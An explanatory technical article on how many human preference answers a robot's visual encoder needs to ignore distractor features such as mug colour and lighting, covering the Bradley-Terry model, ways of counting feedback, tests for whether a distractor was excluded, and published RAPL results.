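# How much human feedback a robot's visual encoder needs to ignore distractor features

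## What a robot's encoder must ignore and how human feedback is counted

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants without writing the goal as code. The person watches short videos of robot behaviour and says which one is better. A program then fits a reward, a function that scores each behaviour, to those answers, and the robot practises until its behaviour scores highly. If the robot works from camera images, a neural network called an encoder first turns each image into a short list of numbers, called the representation. The reward is calculated only from this representation.

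Camera images contain many details that the person does not care about. For example, the owner of a robot arm that moves mugs from a table to a tray wants the mug to stay upright and away from the table edge. The mug's tilt and its distance from the edge are therefore relevant features. The colour of the mug, the pattern of the tablecloth and the lighting are distractor features, because the camera records them but they do not affect which video the owner prefers. If the reward depends partly on colour, a tipped blue mug may score higher than an upright red one.

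*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a closely related task, in which an arm carries a mug past a laptop and the features include height above the table and whether the mug stays upright. The paper points out that the owner's wishes change from day to day, but the features behind them stay the same. For example, a favourite mug should travel low in case it slips, but when steam from a meal interferes with the robot's perception, the robot should keep well clear of the table to avoid collisions. It is therefore worth getting the representation right once, because a distractor left in it is available to every reward later built on it.

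### Why colour and background survive pre-training

Robot builders commonly start with an encoder already trained on a large collection of images. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) started with ResNet-18, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They replaced its classification layer with one that outputs 32 numbers, and used preference rankings to train only this new layer.

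*JEPA-VLA* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much irrelevant information such encoders hold. The researchers froze three encoders and trained a small network on each one's output to recover the lighting settings and background texture of simulated tabletop scenes. The networks recovered these more accurately from DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled still images, and SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text, than from V-JEPA 2, which learned by predicting hidden parts of videos. V-JEPA 2 did best for the positions of the arm and the task objects. The researchers' explanation is that training on still images like DINOv2's preserves detail across the whole picture whether or not a task needs it, while video prediction favours whatever changes in predictable ways. This is plausible, but the experiment only shows what information the encoders' outputs contain. V-JEPA 2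 also holds less information about lighting than the other two, but the experiment doesn't show that it holds none. If a small network can recover the lighting from an encoder's output, a reward trained on that output can use it too.

*CIVIL* (2025) argues against training the encoder to ignore colour and background for every user, because some users want the robot to handle objects of a particular colour or to go by something in the background. Training on images with scrambled colours would then confuse the robot further. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods that remove everything except the task objects, since they can also remove an obstacle or a supporting surface. The mug task has this problem because the table edge matters and the tablecloth does not, yet both occupy the same part of the picture. The image doesn't show which one matters, so that information has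 to come from the person.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from answers, the program needs an assumption about how rewards produce them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, write it for two videos A and B as

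$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(B)-r(A))}}$$

where r is the total reward over the whole video. Suppose a video of an upright mug has reward 3 and a video of a tilted mug has reward 1. The difference is 2, and the model gives an 88% chance that the person picks the upright mug. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 0 gives a coin toss. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, because only the difference enters. Fitting means adjusting the reward until the recorded answers, taken together, are as probable as possible.

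As a hypothetical example, suppose every preferred video shows an upright blue mug and every rejected one shows a tilted red mug. Suppose also that the representation holds just two numbers, one for uprightness and one for blueness, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If both numbers are 1 higher in the preferred video, only the sum of the two weights affects the fit. Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all give the preferred video an 88% chance of being chosen in every pair, so the answers are not enough to distinguish a reward for upright mugs from a reward for blue ones.

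Which of these the program learns depends on the encoder. Standard training starts with weights near zero and raises each in proportion to how much its number differs between the two videos. Changing the mug's colour alters all of its pixels, while tilting it slightly alters few, so suppose the colour number differs three times as much as the uprightness number. Its weight also becomes three times as large, so colour accounts for nine tenths of the reward difference, or 1.8 of the 2 points, and uprightness for the other 0.2. For an upright red mug and a tilted blue one, the reward difference is then 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6. The model gives the upright mug a 17% chance of being preferred, while the owner's real reward would give it 88%. Two videos like these, for which the relevant feature and a distractor favour different answers, form a conflict pair.

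Tien and colleagues found that learned rewards could give weight to irrelevant quantities in simulated tasks where the inputs were physical measurements instead of images. In one task, an arm had to reach a target, and the speed of its joints had no effect on the true reward. Speed and true reward were weakly correlated in the training data, and the fitted reward gave speed a small positive weight. The arm trained on that reward folded up and spun. A weak correlation was enough to cause this because the arm could move its joints much faster than anything in the training data. Mug colour is safer because an arm cannot repaint a mug, but colour could still affect which mug it picks up first.

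Their feeding task failed for a different reason. Nearly all the training videos showed the spoon approaching the face from the front, and the fitted reward used the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. It therefore scored a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one at the mouth. Removing distractors does not fix this, because the distance between spoon and mouth is a relevant feature.

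With images, Tian and colleagues found that a reward trained directly on 150 rankings drew heavily on the robot's own arm and the background.

### Three situations a distractor can be in

How much an answer teaches about a distractor depends on how that distractor varies across the videos.

If mug colour varies independently of the preference, for instance because someone picked a mug at random for each recording, blue mugs win some comparisons and lose others, and fitting pulls the weight on colour towards zero. With few comparisons, however, one colour may still win most of them by chance. If two colours are equally common, half of all comparisons show the same colour twice and carry no information about the effect of colour. Of 20 comparisons, about ten show different colours, and there is about an 11% chance that one colour wins at least eight of those ten. Of 100 comparisons, about 50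 show different colours, and the chance that one colour wins at least 40 of them is below one in ten thousand. These calculations treat each comparison as a coin toss and cover a single distractor, but more comparisons of the same kind generally help when distractors vary independently of the preference.

Colour may also vary with the preference. Tien and colleagues name two sources of this, a shared cause and a bias in how the data were produced. In the mug task, the red mugs might have a slippery glaze that makes the gripper tilt them more often. If colour matches the preference perfectly, a thousand more comparisons drawn the same way add no evidence for telling the two apart, because none is a conflict pair. If colour agrees with the preference in 95% of comparisons, one in twenty is a conflict pair, and a set of 20 comparisons has a 36% chance of containing none. A single conflict pair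 is still weak evidence, because the program may fit the other nineteen comparisons and treat that answer as a mistake. Asking a different set of questions helps in these cases.

The third possibility is that the distractor never varies. Suppose every video was shot on the same white tablecloth. The cloth's contribution to the representation is then identical in both videos of every pair and cancels in the subtraction, so the answers neither raise nor lower its weight. The encoder keeps whatever sensitivity to tablecloths it had from pre-training. This may do little harm if the reward is a simple weighted sum, because a new checked cloth adds the same amount to the reward for every behaviour on it and doesn't change their ranking. With a neural network the ranking could change, because the network's response to a tilted mug can depend on the cloth underneath.

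This third case is probably the most common one outside the laboratory. *RoboMP-DINOv2* notes that robots at work meet backgrounds and object colours that their training never included. An encoder may tie an object to the colours it had in training even when the robot has been told which regions of the image matter. Asking people more questions about the old videos doesn't solve this problem. Somebody has to record new videos with the scene changed, for example with a different tablecloth.

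A single set of videos can contain all three situations. For example, mug colours may vary at random, the lighting may correlate with success because the good runs took place at a certain time of day, and the tablecloth may stay the same throughout. Whether 100 comparisons are enough then depends on the distractor.

### Answers, videos and hours

Published feedback totals are also hard to compare because researchers count different things. A comparison is one answer about two videos. In most of this work, a ranking is one answer that puts three videos in order. In a similarity query, which Bobu and colleagues introduced, a person picks the two most similar of three behaviours without judging which is better.

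Counting the possible answers is one way to put these on a common scale. The table gives the results in bits, where one bit is the most a single yes-or-no answer can carry. The figures are calculated upper limits, and a real answer usually carries less.

| Kind of answer | Videos watched | Possible answers | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Similarity query | 3 | 3 | 1.6 |
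| Ranking of three | 3 | 6 | 2.6 |
| Full order of 40 videos | 40 | 40 factorial | 159 |

A ranking of three videos implies three comparisons: first over second, second over third, and first over third. The last follows from the other two, so the ranking gives less information than three separate answers. The count can also depend on the training method. Tian and colleagues treat the best video in each ranking as an anchor and train on a single comparison, that the second-best video should lie closer to the anchor than the worst does. A table could accurately list their 150 rankings as 150 training terms, 300 comparisons between neighbours in the rankings, or 450 comparisons in all.

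The gap between the number of comparisons and the information they contain gets much wider with longer rankings. Tien and colleagues built their smallest dataset by taking every pair among 40 trajectories (recorded runs of the robot), which gives 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 comparisons. Their largest used 324 trajectories and has 52,326 comparisons. A known reward function supplied the labels, so they never contradict one another, and the 780 labels contain no more information than the order of the 40 trajectories, which is 159 bits. The same calculation gives about 2,240 bits for the largest dataset, roughly 4% of its number of comparisons.

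For distractors, the number of different videos matters at least as much as the number of comparisons. Forty videos can be paired in 780 ways, but they show at most forty mugs. If all the tilted mugs are red, that coincidence holds across all 780 pairs. A dataset of 780 pairs from 1,560 separate videos would have far more chances to include a tilted mug of another color. Both datasets contain 780 comparisons, so a budget stated only in comparisons doesn't distinguish them.

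Human time is a third unit for counting feedback. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* that collecting 200 rankings for one task on a real robot took about a day. Assuming an eight-hour day, that is about 2.4 minutes per ranking, presumably including the time to run the robot and make the videos. Bobu and colleagues found that the time their participants needed varied from one query to the next. Simulated labelers, which are programs that answer from a known reward function, take no human time, which is one reason simulated datasets can run to tens of thousands of pairs.

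The count of human answers leaves out some human effort. The hardware experiments of Tian and colleagues used 20 human rankings per task to train a reward, which then produced 200 synthetic rankings for tuning the robot's behaviour. Only the 20 human rankings count as human feedback. But the robot had already learned from 100 demonstrations of each task, and a builder who starts without a working robot has to collect those as well.

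## Testing whether a distractor has been excluded

Suppose the owner of the mug-moving robot has answered 100 comparisons and wants to know whether that was enough to remove mug colour from the reward. The owner needs a test with a pass mark, because the number of comparisons alone can't show whether colour still affects the reward. Researchers use several tests, which can detect different failures.

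### Held-out accuracy

The usual test is held-out accuracy. The researcher sets some comparisons aside, fits the reward to the rest and measures how often it predicts the held-out ones correctly. This takes little effort, but the held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training ones and contain the same coincidences. If mug colour agrees with the owner's preference in 95% of comparisons, a reward that depends on colour alone will score about 95%.

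Tien and colleagues measured how badly a robot can behave even when its learned reward tests as accurate. The spinning arm comes from a simulated task called Reacher, and the spoon behind the patient's head from one called Feeding. In a third task, Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. All three use physical measurements, not images. To get runs of varying quality, the researchers took an expert policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. They then used the true reward to label the better run in every pair. They fitted a small neural network to 780, 7,140 or 52,326 of these comparisons, trained a new policy on the resulting reward for a million steps, and checked how often that policy succeeded. They tested the network's accuracy on 1,770 comparisons among 60 new runs.

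The table gives accuracy first and policy success second, both averaged over three training runs. HalfCheetah is a fourth task, in which a simulated two-legged runner has to move forward fast. Its accuracy comes from the validation set, the comparisons used to decide when to stop training.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
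| Reacher | 93.9% / 4.0% | 96.2% / 5.3% | 96.6% / 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 89.1% / 5.7% | 96.0% / 43.7% | 97.6% / 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 86.9% / 0.0% | 91.8% / 0.3% | 92.8% / 1.3% | 97.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 97.1% / 39.7% | 99.3% / 64.7% | 99.7% / 33.0% | 86.0% |

A policy can also fail because its training went badly. To rule this out, the researchers used the learned reward to score both the failed policy and the good policy trained on the true reward. In Reacher, Feeding and Itch Scratching, the learned reward was higher for the failed policy at every dataset size. With the largest Reacher dataset, it gave the failed policy 45.0 and the good one 3.4, while the true reward gave them −42.7 and −5.6. Training had therefore succeeded in maximising the learned reward, but that reward was wrong. Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that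 has low error on comparisons not used in training but produces bad behaviour when a robot optimises it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term reward confusion for cases where the reward depends on features that merely accompany the preferred behaviour.

The spinning Reacher arm shows how an accuracy test can miss this problem. The learned reward correctly gave a lower score to a run in which the arm only folded up than to one in which it reached the target. It scored folding up and then spinning fast far above both, but a test set built like the training data contained no spinning that fast, so it had little chance of revealing the error.

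Reacher is the only task in which a distractor clearly got into the reward. The main error in Feeding was the use of a signed spoon distance, which is a relevant feature used wrongly. Itch Scratching failed similarly. Its reward used a signed distance to the itch and also favoured movement in two of the arm's joints, although the true reward penalises movement. The three tasks are therefore strong evidence against relying on held-out accuracy, but weaker evidence about distractors.

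Extra comparisons can still help. With more comparisons, success in Feeding rose from 5.7% to 60.3%. In HalfCheetah, the reward fitted to 780 comparisons scored the worse policy higher, the one fitted to 7,140 scored the two about equally, and the one fitted to 52,326 scored the better policy much higher. Tien and colleagues attribute the HalfCheetah improvement to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs. They attribute the low success at the largest size to a failure of policy training.

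### Comparing the reward with a known one

In simulation, a researcher can write the true reward as a formula and check the learned reward against it. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) does this for rewards predicted from images of tabletop tasks, using separately collected runs. An owner who could write such a formula would not need to answer comparisons, so this test is mainly useful for developing methods.

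The result also depends heavily on which situations are compared. Tien and colleagues used the EPIC distance, a 2020 measure that is 0 for two equivalent rewards and 1 for two opposite ones, to compare a large and a small reward network with the true reward. In situations from the training data, the large network was slightly closer to the true reward, at 0.210 against 0.233 for the small one. In situations that robots reached while optimising the learned rewards, it was further away, at 0.707 against 0.598. The distance is calculated from a correlation, and converting it back gives the large network a correlation with the true reward of about 0.91 in the training situations and about zero in the others.

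Another version of the test checks only whether a model puts events in the right order. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) edited robot videos to change the background, add irrelevant objects or recolour things other than the target. It then measured the rank correlation between its model's estimates of task progress and the true order of the frames. The correlation on the edited videos was 0.906, or 0.958 when the model also received reference frames from the unedited run. An older model scored 0.939 without reference frames. However, a high rank correlation within one video does not rule out a reward that adds five points to every frame with a checked tablecloth. That error is harmless if the cloth stays the same whatever the robot does, but the same error with mug colour would be harmful because the robot can choose which mug to pick up.

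### Attention and gradient maps

A gradient map shows how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly. With images, gradient and attention maps highlight the parts of the picture that influence the output most, which makes them useful for finding distractors that nobody thought to name. Tian and colleagues' finding about the robot's own arm and the background came from attention maps.

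A distractor with a small gradient can still change the reward a lot if its value varies widely, as joint speed did in Reacher. In a made-up example, a weight of 0.1 on speed adds 0.2 to the reward at a speed of 2, but 5 at a speed of 50. Tien and colleagues found the cause of the spinning by comparing the gradients with a second chart, which showed how widely each input varied while the trained arm moved. The gradient map also showed mistakes about relevant features, such as a reward for moving away from the target along one axis.

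Image maps also show only which part of the image affects the reward, not which property of that part is responsible. A reward that depends on the mug's tilt, as the owner wants, would produce a bright patch over the mug, but so would a reward that depends on the mug's colour.

### Policy success

Training the robot and counting its successes is the most complete test, because it includes whatever the robot finds when it optimises the reward. But it is slow, and a failure doesn't show what caused it. For example, anyone who saw only the success rate for HalfCheetah at 52,326 comparisons would think the reward was bad.

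A high success rate can also hide a robot's reliance on a distractor if the test scene looks like the training scene. A robot whose reward depends on mugs being blue will do well in a kitchen where every mug is blue. *Ego Guidance* (2026) shows how much a changed scene can matter, although the policy it tested, the general-purpose π0.5, learned from demonstrations and not from preferences. π0.5 succeeded in 90% of trials on two tasks, but success fell to 35% when the researchers put a similar object beside the target, such as a carrot next to the cucumber the robot had to move.

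An average over several kinds of change can also hide a failure on the one kind a robot's owner expects. *Mask World Model* (2026) tested policies on four real tasks with new tablecloths, different lighting and recoloured objects. Its method kept 62% of its original success rate on average. When only the tablecloth changed, it succeeded in 27.5% of trials and a competing policy in 3.8%.

### Changing only the distractor

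The most direct test is to change only the distractor and check whether the reward changes. Once the owner has named mug colour as a distractor, we already know that changing it should not affect the reward, so the test needs new or edited videos but no new preference labels.

1. List the colours that the robot will meet, including any that were missing from the training videos.
2. Choose videos that played no part in training, some of good behaviour and some of bad.
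3. Make a copy of each video in which only the mug's colour differs.
4. Calculate the reward for the original and for the copy, and record the difference.
5. Compare this difference with the reward gap between a good and a bad run in the same scene.
6. Count the video as a failure if the difference exceeds a limit set beforehand.

The fifth step is needed because the scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, so a shift of 0.5 could be negligible or very large. In the earlier example of upright blue mugs and tilted red ones, the fitted reward gave 1.8 points for blue and 0.2 for upright. Recolouring a red mug blue would therefore raise its reward by 1.8, nine times the gap between upright and tilted. If the reward matched the owner's real preference, the shift would be 0 and the gap would be 2.

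A reasonable upper limit for the shift is half the smallest reward gap that the owner cares about. If colour changes each video's reward by less than that, recolouring both mugs cannot reverse the order of two videos separated by at least that gap. A stricter limit allows for shifts from other distractors.

Making the copies takes most of the effort. A simulator can render the same motion again with a different mug. On a real robot, the owner can replay the recorded motion with another mug, though one with a smoother glaze may slip, which would change more than the colour. A third option is to use an image-editing model. *World-Gymnast* (2026) used Google's Nano Banana to add irrelevant objects to the opening images of robot tasks, instructing it not to move or alter anything already there. For a whole video, the edit has to stay consistent from frame to frame. The editing may also leave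 traces that the encoder picks up. Editing some mugs to the colour they already have can test for this, because any change in reward for those mugs comes from the editing.

A reward that gives every video the same score would pass this test. The owner therefore also needs to test a few changes that should affect the reward, such as tilting the mug.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, ran both kinds of check on four rewards trained on videos, without preference labels. They heavily altered the lighting in successful runs without changing the motion. Separately, they shuffled nearby frames, which disrupts the motion but leaves each image intact. The table, which includes their own method, DiTaR, shows how far each reward moved from its original value.

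| Reward | Lighting, simulation | Shuffling, simulation | Lighting, real robot | Shuffling, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiTaR | 19.4% | −22.2% | 1.6% | −3.2% |
| Diffusion Reward | 39.3% | −0.6% | 21.0% | +0.1% |
| VIPER | 49.7% | −10.2% | 29.5% | −10.0% |
| ReWiND | 30.1% | +0.1% | 10.2% | +0.2% |

Changing the lighting moved the three older rewards much more than shuffling the frames did, though a reward should respond more to shuffling. DiTaR did better, but in simulation its shift from lighting was still nearly as large as its response to disrupted motion. The comparison is rough because the shuffling figures are signed, so rises and falls in different videos may partly cancel. ReWiND also did respond when the researchers shuffled longer chunks of the simulated videos. A failed run would be a better control than shuffled frames, which are an odd substitute for bad behaviour.

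Passing this test shows only that the current reward depends little on mug colour. The encoder's representation may still contain mug colour, with a weight near zero in that reward. An owner who plans to reuse the encoder should also check that the distance between the representations of the original and the copy is small compared with the distance between those of an upright and a tilted mug. Alternatively, the owner can train a small network to recover mug colour from the representation, as Miao and colleagues did for lighting and background.

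The test covers only the distractors that somebody has named. It would not have detected the signed spoon distance, because that is a relevant feature. It could also have missed the spinning arm if the researchers had varied joint speed only within the range of the training data. The test should therefore vary each distractor as far as the robot could change it, and somebody should still watch what the robot does after training.

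### How many changes to test

Suppose a randomly chosen change fails the test with probability p. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them in a row all pass is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With p = 0.05 and n = 59, the probability of no failures is 0.0485. If the true failure rate were 5% or higher, 59 passes without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time, so the owner can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. With 58 passes the probability is 0.051, slightly too high for that claim.

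Ten passes out of ten, a common number of trials in robot experiments, only show that the failure rate is below about 26%, and 20 out of 20 show that it is below about 14%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 passes out of 299. If the owner decides beforehand to allow one failure, showing that the rate is below 5% takes 93 tests instead of 59. Allowing one failure may be the better plan, because a fairly good reward that fails on 1% of changes still has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 tests.

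The 59 tests also have to be separate cases. Recolouring one video 59 times mostly tests the encoder on that one video, and 59 frames from three videos are closer to three tests than to 59. Each ranking in Tian and colleagues' robot experiment took 2.4 minutes. If the owner re-stages every run and each takes that long, the whole test takes about two hours and twenty minutes.

The 5% limit applies only to the kinds of change that the owner sampled. Fifty-nine passes with a second mug in the far corner of the table would not establish that limit for a second mug where the target usually stands. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, placed an irrelevant object in the target's usual position. Success collapsed for all the models tested, because the policies often went to the remembered position.

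The owner can run 59 tests each for mug colour, tablecloth and lighting, or 177 in total. Changing all three at random in every video takes only 59 tests. If all 59 pass, they put an upper bound on the failure rate for such combined changes, but after a failure the owner has to change the distractors one at a time to find the cause.

### Where the 2022 result stands

Tien and colleagues worked with physical measurements, which left open whether the same thing happens with images. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation. Each scene had two cubes of different sizes and colours, and the simulated labeler always preferred the run in which the robot handled the larger one. In the training data for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour, red for Pick and Pull and blue for Push and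 Place. The researchers then swapped the colours, which made every comparison a conflict pair.

The table shows the accuracy of a standard reward fitted to each task separately. The image version used 500 comparisons per task, and the version with physical measurements used 1,000.

| Task | Images, original colours | Images, swapped | Measurements, original colours | Measurements, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
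| Pick | 83.3% | 16.7% | 98.0% | 54.0% |
| Push | 100% | 61.0% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Place | 98.0% | 46.0% | 100% | 83.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 5.3% | 100% | 86.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the image version of Pull, the reward was right about every comparison before the swap and wrong about nearly 95% afterwards, so it depended almost entirely on colour. Background colour had a similar effect in another simulated test, where accuracy after a swap was 23.3% on one pushing task and 11.3% on another. The image version did worse than the measurement version in all four cube tasks. The two versions also differed in the number of comparisons, clip length and how the researchers produced the motions, so this doesn't measure the effect of images alone.

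More comparisons helped only a little. Using physical measurements, the researchers trained one reward on Pick and Place together and raised the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task. Accuracy after the swap rose from 57.3% to 69.3% on Pick. On Place, it rose from 66.7% to 82.0% with 1,000 comparisons, then fell to 76.7% with 2,000. This is roughly what one would expect, since neither task contains a conflict pair and the only evidence against colour was that the larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other.

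A test on swapped scenes also seems to predict behaviour, which held-out accuracy did not do for Tien and colleagues. In their experiment with label noise, 99.5% validation accuracy could go with a worse result than 98.5%. In separate simulated tasks, Hwang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between a reward's accuracy outside its training conditions and the success of the policy trained on it. However, they compared only four ways of fitting the reward, and their policies learned from recorded runs, so they had less opportunity to discover something like the spinning arm.

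The 2022 warning about held-out accuracy therefore still stands, and experiments with images now support it. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) makes the broader claim that recent vision-based rewards tend to memorise the pixels of their training scenes, but the direct evidence is narrower. Hwang and colleagues made colour match the preference perfectly, which is the worst case, and used simulated labels throughout. Li and colleagues included real robot videos, but their rewards did not come from preferences. No one appears to have run a single-change test on a reward fitted to real people's comparisons of real robot videos.

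## What published systems achieved with 20 to 300 rankings

Most published feedback budgets come from experiments that measured how often a robot succeeded, but didn't vary a distractor while keeping everything else the same. The most detailed budgets are for Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL). Tian and colleagues introduced RAPL in 2023, when they tested it only in simulation, and used it on a real robot arm a year later. Their work appears to contain the only published curve of robot success against the number of rankings used to train the visual encoder.

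### How RAPL trains the encoder

RAPL uses the rankings only to train the encoder. The reward then comes from comparing the robot's behaviour with videos of the task done well. The procedure has five steps:

1. The program picks three videos at random, and a person or a simulated labeler ranks them.
2. The program measures how far the second-best and the worst video each lie from the best one in the encoder's representation.
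3. It adjusts the encoder so that the second-best video lies closer to the best one than the worst video does.
4. After training on all the rankings, it freezes the encoder.
5. The robot practises, and its reward is higher the more its camera images resemble those of an expert video, according to the frozen encoder.

If A is the best video, B the second-best and C the worst, the model behind the third step is

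$$P(\text{B is more like A than C is}) = \frac{e^{-d(A,B)}}{e^{-d(A,B)} + e^{-d(A,C)}}$$

where d is the distance between two videos. This is the Bradley-Terry model with distances in place of rewards. Two videos can show the same motion at different speeds, so comparing the tenth frame of one with the tenth frame of the other would be misleading. RAPL instead uses optimal transport, a method that matches the frames of one video to those of the other so that the total difference is as small as possible. That smallest total is the distance.

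A made-up example shows how this removes a distractor. Suppose the best video shows an upright blue mug. A slight tilt adds 1 to a video's distance from it, tipping the mug over adds 3, and a different mug colour adds 4. If the slightly tilted mug is red and the tipped one blue, the distances are 5 and 3. The model then gives the labeler's answer only a 12% chance, so fitting strongly reduces the contribution of colour. If the slightly tilted mug is blue and the tipped one red, the distances are 1 and 7. The model already gives the labeler's answer a chance of more than 99%, so fitting hardly changes anything.

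With two equally common colours that vary independently of the preference, a quarter of all rankings are of the first kind and a quarter are of the second. The other half carry no information about colour, because the second-best and worst mugs have the same colour. A set of 150 rankings would contain about 37 that strongly reduce the contribution of colour. Their effect weakens as that contribution shrinks, and the two kinds of ranking balance once colour contributes nothing.

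RAPL can work with so few rankings partly because it trains so little of the network. ResNet-18 turns each image into 512 numbers before its classification layer. RAPL's new layer combines these into 32, which takes 512 × 32 = 16,384 weights, while the other 11 million or so stay fixed. The rankings can therefore only change how much each pattern that ResNet-18 already detects contributes to the distance. If the 512 numbers mix colour and tilt so thoroughly that no weighted sum separates them, more rankings won't help. A builder who retrains the whole encoder may need more rankings than RAPL did.

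### Why it also needs expert videos

The usual alternative is direct reward learning, in which a network maps an image directly to a reward. The network has to learn from the rankings both which visual details matter and which values of them are good. In RAPL, expert videos show which values are good, and Tian and colleagues used ten videos for each simulated task. For every run, the program picks the expert video closest to what the robot did and rewards each frame according to how well it matches that video.

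RAPL therefore had information that direct reward learning did not. To check whether the expert videos alone explained its success, the researchers combined the same kind of reward with five other encoders. These included a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet without any rankings, and R3M, which was trained on videos of everyday human activity. None of the five got much above 10% success in simulated manipulation, while RAPL reached about 70%, so the rankings clearly made a large difference.

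The researchers did not test the encoder from direct reward learning with the expert-video reward, so we can't tell how much of RAPL's advantage over direct reward learning comes from training on distances and how much from the ten videos.

### Success with 25, 50, 100 and 150 rankings

The learning curve comes from a simulated task called grouping, in which a Franka arm, a common research robot, has to push two objects into a goal region on a table. The simulated labeler prefers runs where the arm pushes both objects at once to runs where it pushes them one at a time. A run counts as a success if the robot completes the task with a high true reward.

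The first two columns of the table give the figures from Tian and colleagues, and the other columns are calculations. The last column uses the earlier estimate of 2.4 minutes per ranking to show how long the same numbers of rankings might take on a real robot.

| Rankings | Success | Gain in points | Gain per 25 added rankings | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45% | – | – | 1 hour |
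| 50 | 58% | 13 | 13 | 2 hours |
| 100 | 65% | 7 | 3.5 | 4 hours |
| 150 | 70% | 5 | 2.5 | 6 hours |

ResNet-18 reached about 10% at most without rankings. The first 25 rankings helped most, adding roughly 35 points. The next 25 added 13 points, and the last 100 added 12.

The gains shrink partly because RAPL was approaching the highest success rate to be expected from this training setup. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded about 70% of the time, and RAPL matched it with 150 rankings. The shortfall from that level roughly halved each time the number of rankings doubled, from 25 points with 25 rankings to 12 with 50 and 5 with 100. In a task where training on the true reward leads to 95% success, 150 rankings might still fall short, and this curve doesn't show by how much.

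The later gains are also small enough to be due to chance. If each success rate came from 100 test runs, the difference between 65% and 70% would have an uncertainty of about 13 percentage points either way. Variation in which rankings were collected would add more uncertainty. The jump from about 10% to 45% is much too large for this uncertainty to matter, but a builder shouldn't rely on the difference between 100 and 150 rankings.

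The curve also comes from a scene with no extra objects and no deliberate variation in colour, though the encoder still had to ignore the robot's arm and the background. The curve therefore shows how many rankings RAPL needed to learn one preference in a fairly plain scene, but not how many it takes to make an encoder ignore mug colour.

### Direct reward learning with 150 and 300 rankings

Given the same 150 rankings, direct reward learning reached at most about 10% success on grouping. Tian and colleagues checked whether poor policy training was to blame. After 350 rounds of training, the robot scored high on the learned reward, but its true success rate was still near zero, so the learned reward was wrong. Tien and colleagues also got wrong rewards in three of their tasks, even with 52,326 comparisons. The RAPL papers don't report the learned reward's accuracy on held-out data, which is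 the usual test, so it isn't clear whether that test would have caught the problem.

The researchers then doubled the number of rankings to 300. Attention maps showed that the encoder relied slightly more on the objects, but still heavily on the robot's arm. They write that the policy improved slightly and that RAPL did better "by 75% with 50% less training data".

The text doesn't state what the 75% is a percentage of. It can't mean percentage points, because RAPL's success rate was only about 70%. If RAPL's rate was 75% higher than that of direct reward learning, direct reward learning succeeded about 40% of the time. This reading fits the 2023 paper, which elsewhere describes a rise from 60% to 80% as a 33% improvement. If direct reward learning's rate was instead 75% lower than RAPL's, it was about 17.5%. That fits better with "slightly improved", since the rate started at 10% or less.

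On either reading, RAPL with 25 rankings and ten expert videos did better than direct reward learning with 300 rankings, though on the first reading only by 45% to 40%. The researchers didn't test direct reward learning with more than 300 rankings, so we don't know how many it would need to reach 70%.

The gap between RAPL and direct reward learning also depends on the scene. In X-Magical, a visually simple 2D simulation in which shapes push blocks, Tian and colleagues call direct reward learning with 150 rankings a competitive baseline. RAPL succeeded about 80% of the time in a task with an off-limits zone and about 60% in a version of the grouping task, matching the true reward in both. Direct reward learning fell far behind only in the more realistic simulator. The more detailed images there may have given the learned reward more irrelevant features to depend on, but the robot and the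 physics also changed.

### The clutter task

A second simulated task, called clutter, deliberately includes distractors. The table holds two rectangular blocks and four cubes, in red, green and the same blue as the goal region. The labeler wants the robot to push the rectangular blocks into the goal region together and leave the cubes alone. To do this reliably, the arm has to grasp one block and push the other with it. Tian and colleagues describe object colour as the distractor.

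With 150 rankings, RAPL reached about 65% success, similar to a policy trained on the true reward. Direct reward learning with the same rankings reached at most about 10%, as did the other encoders.

The researchers also measured how well each learned reward followed the true reward throughout a video. The table shows the average rank correlation across 100 videos, where 1 means the two rewards put every moment in the same order and 0 means no relation. All the rewards except the direct one use expert videos.

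| Reward | Grouping | Clutter | Grouping with a different arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward learning | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MVP encoder | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MVP, adapted to the task images | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet encoder | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M encoder | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

MVP is an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Adapting it to images of the task without human preferences helped a little, but far less than the rankings did.

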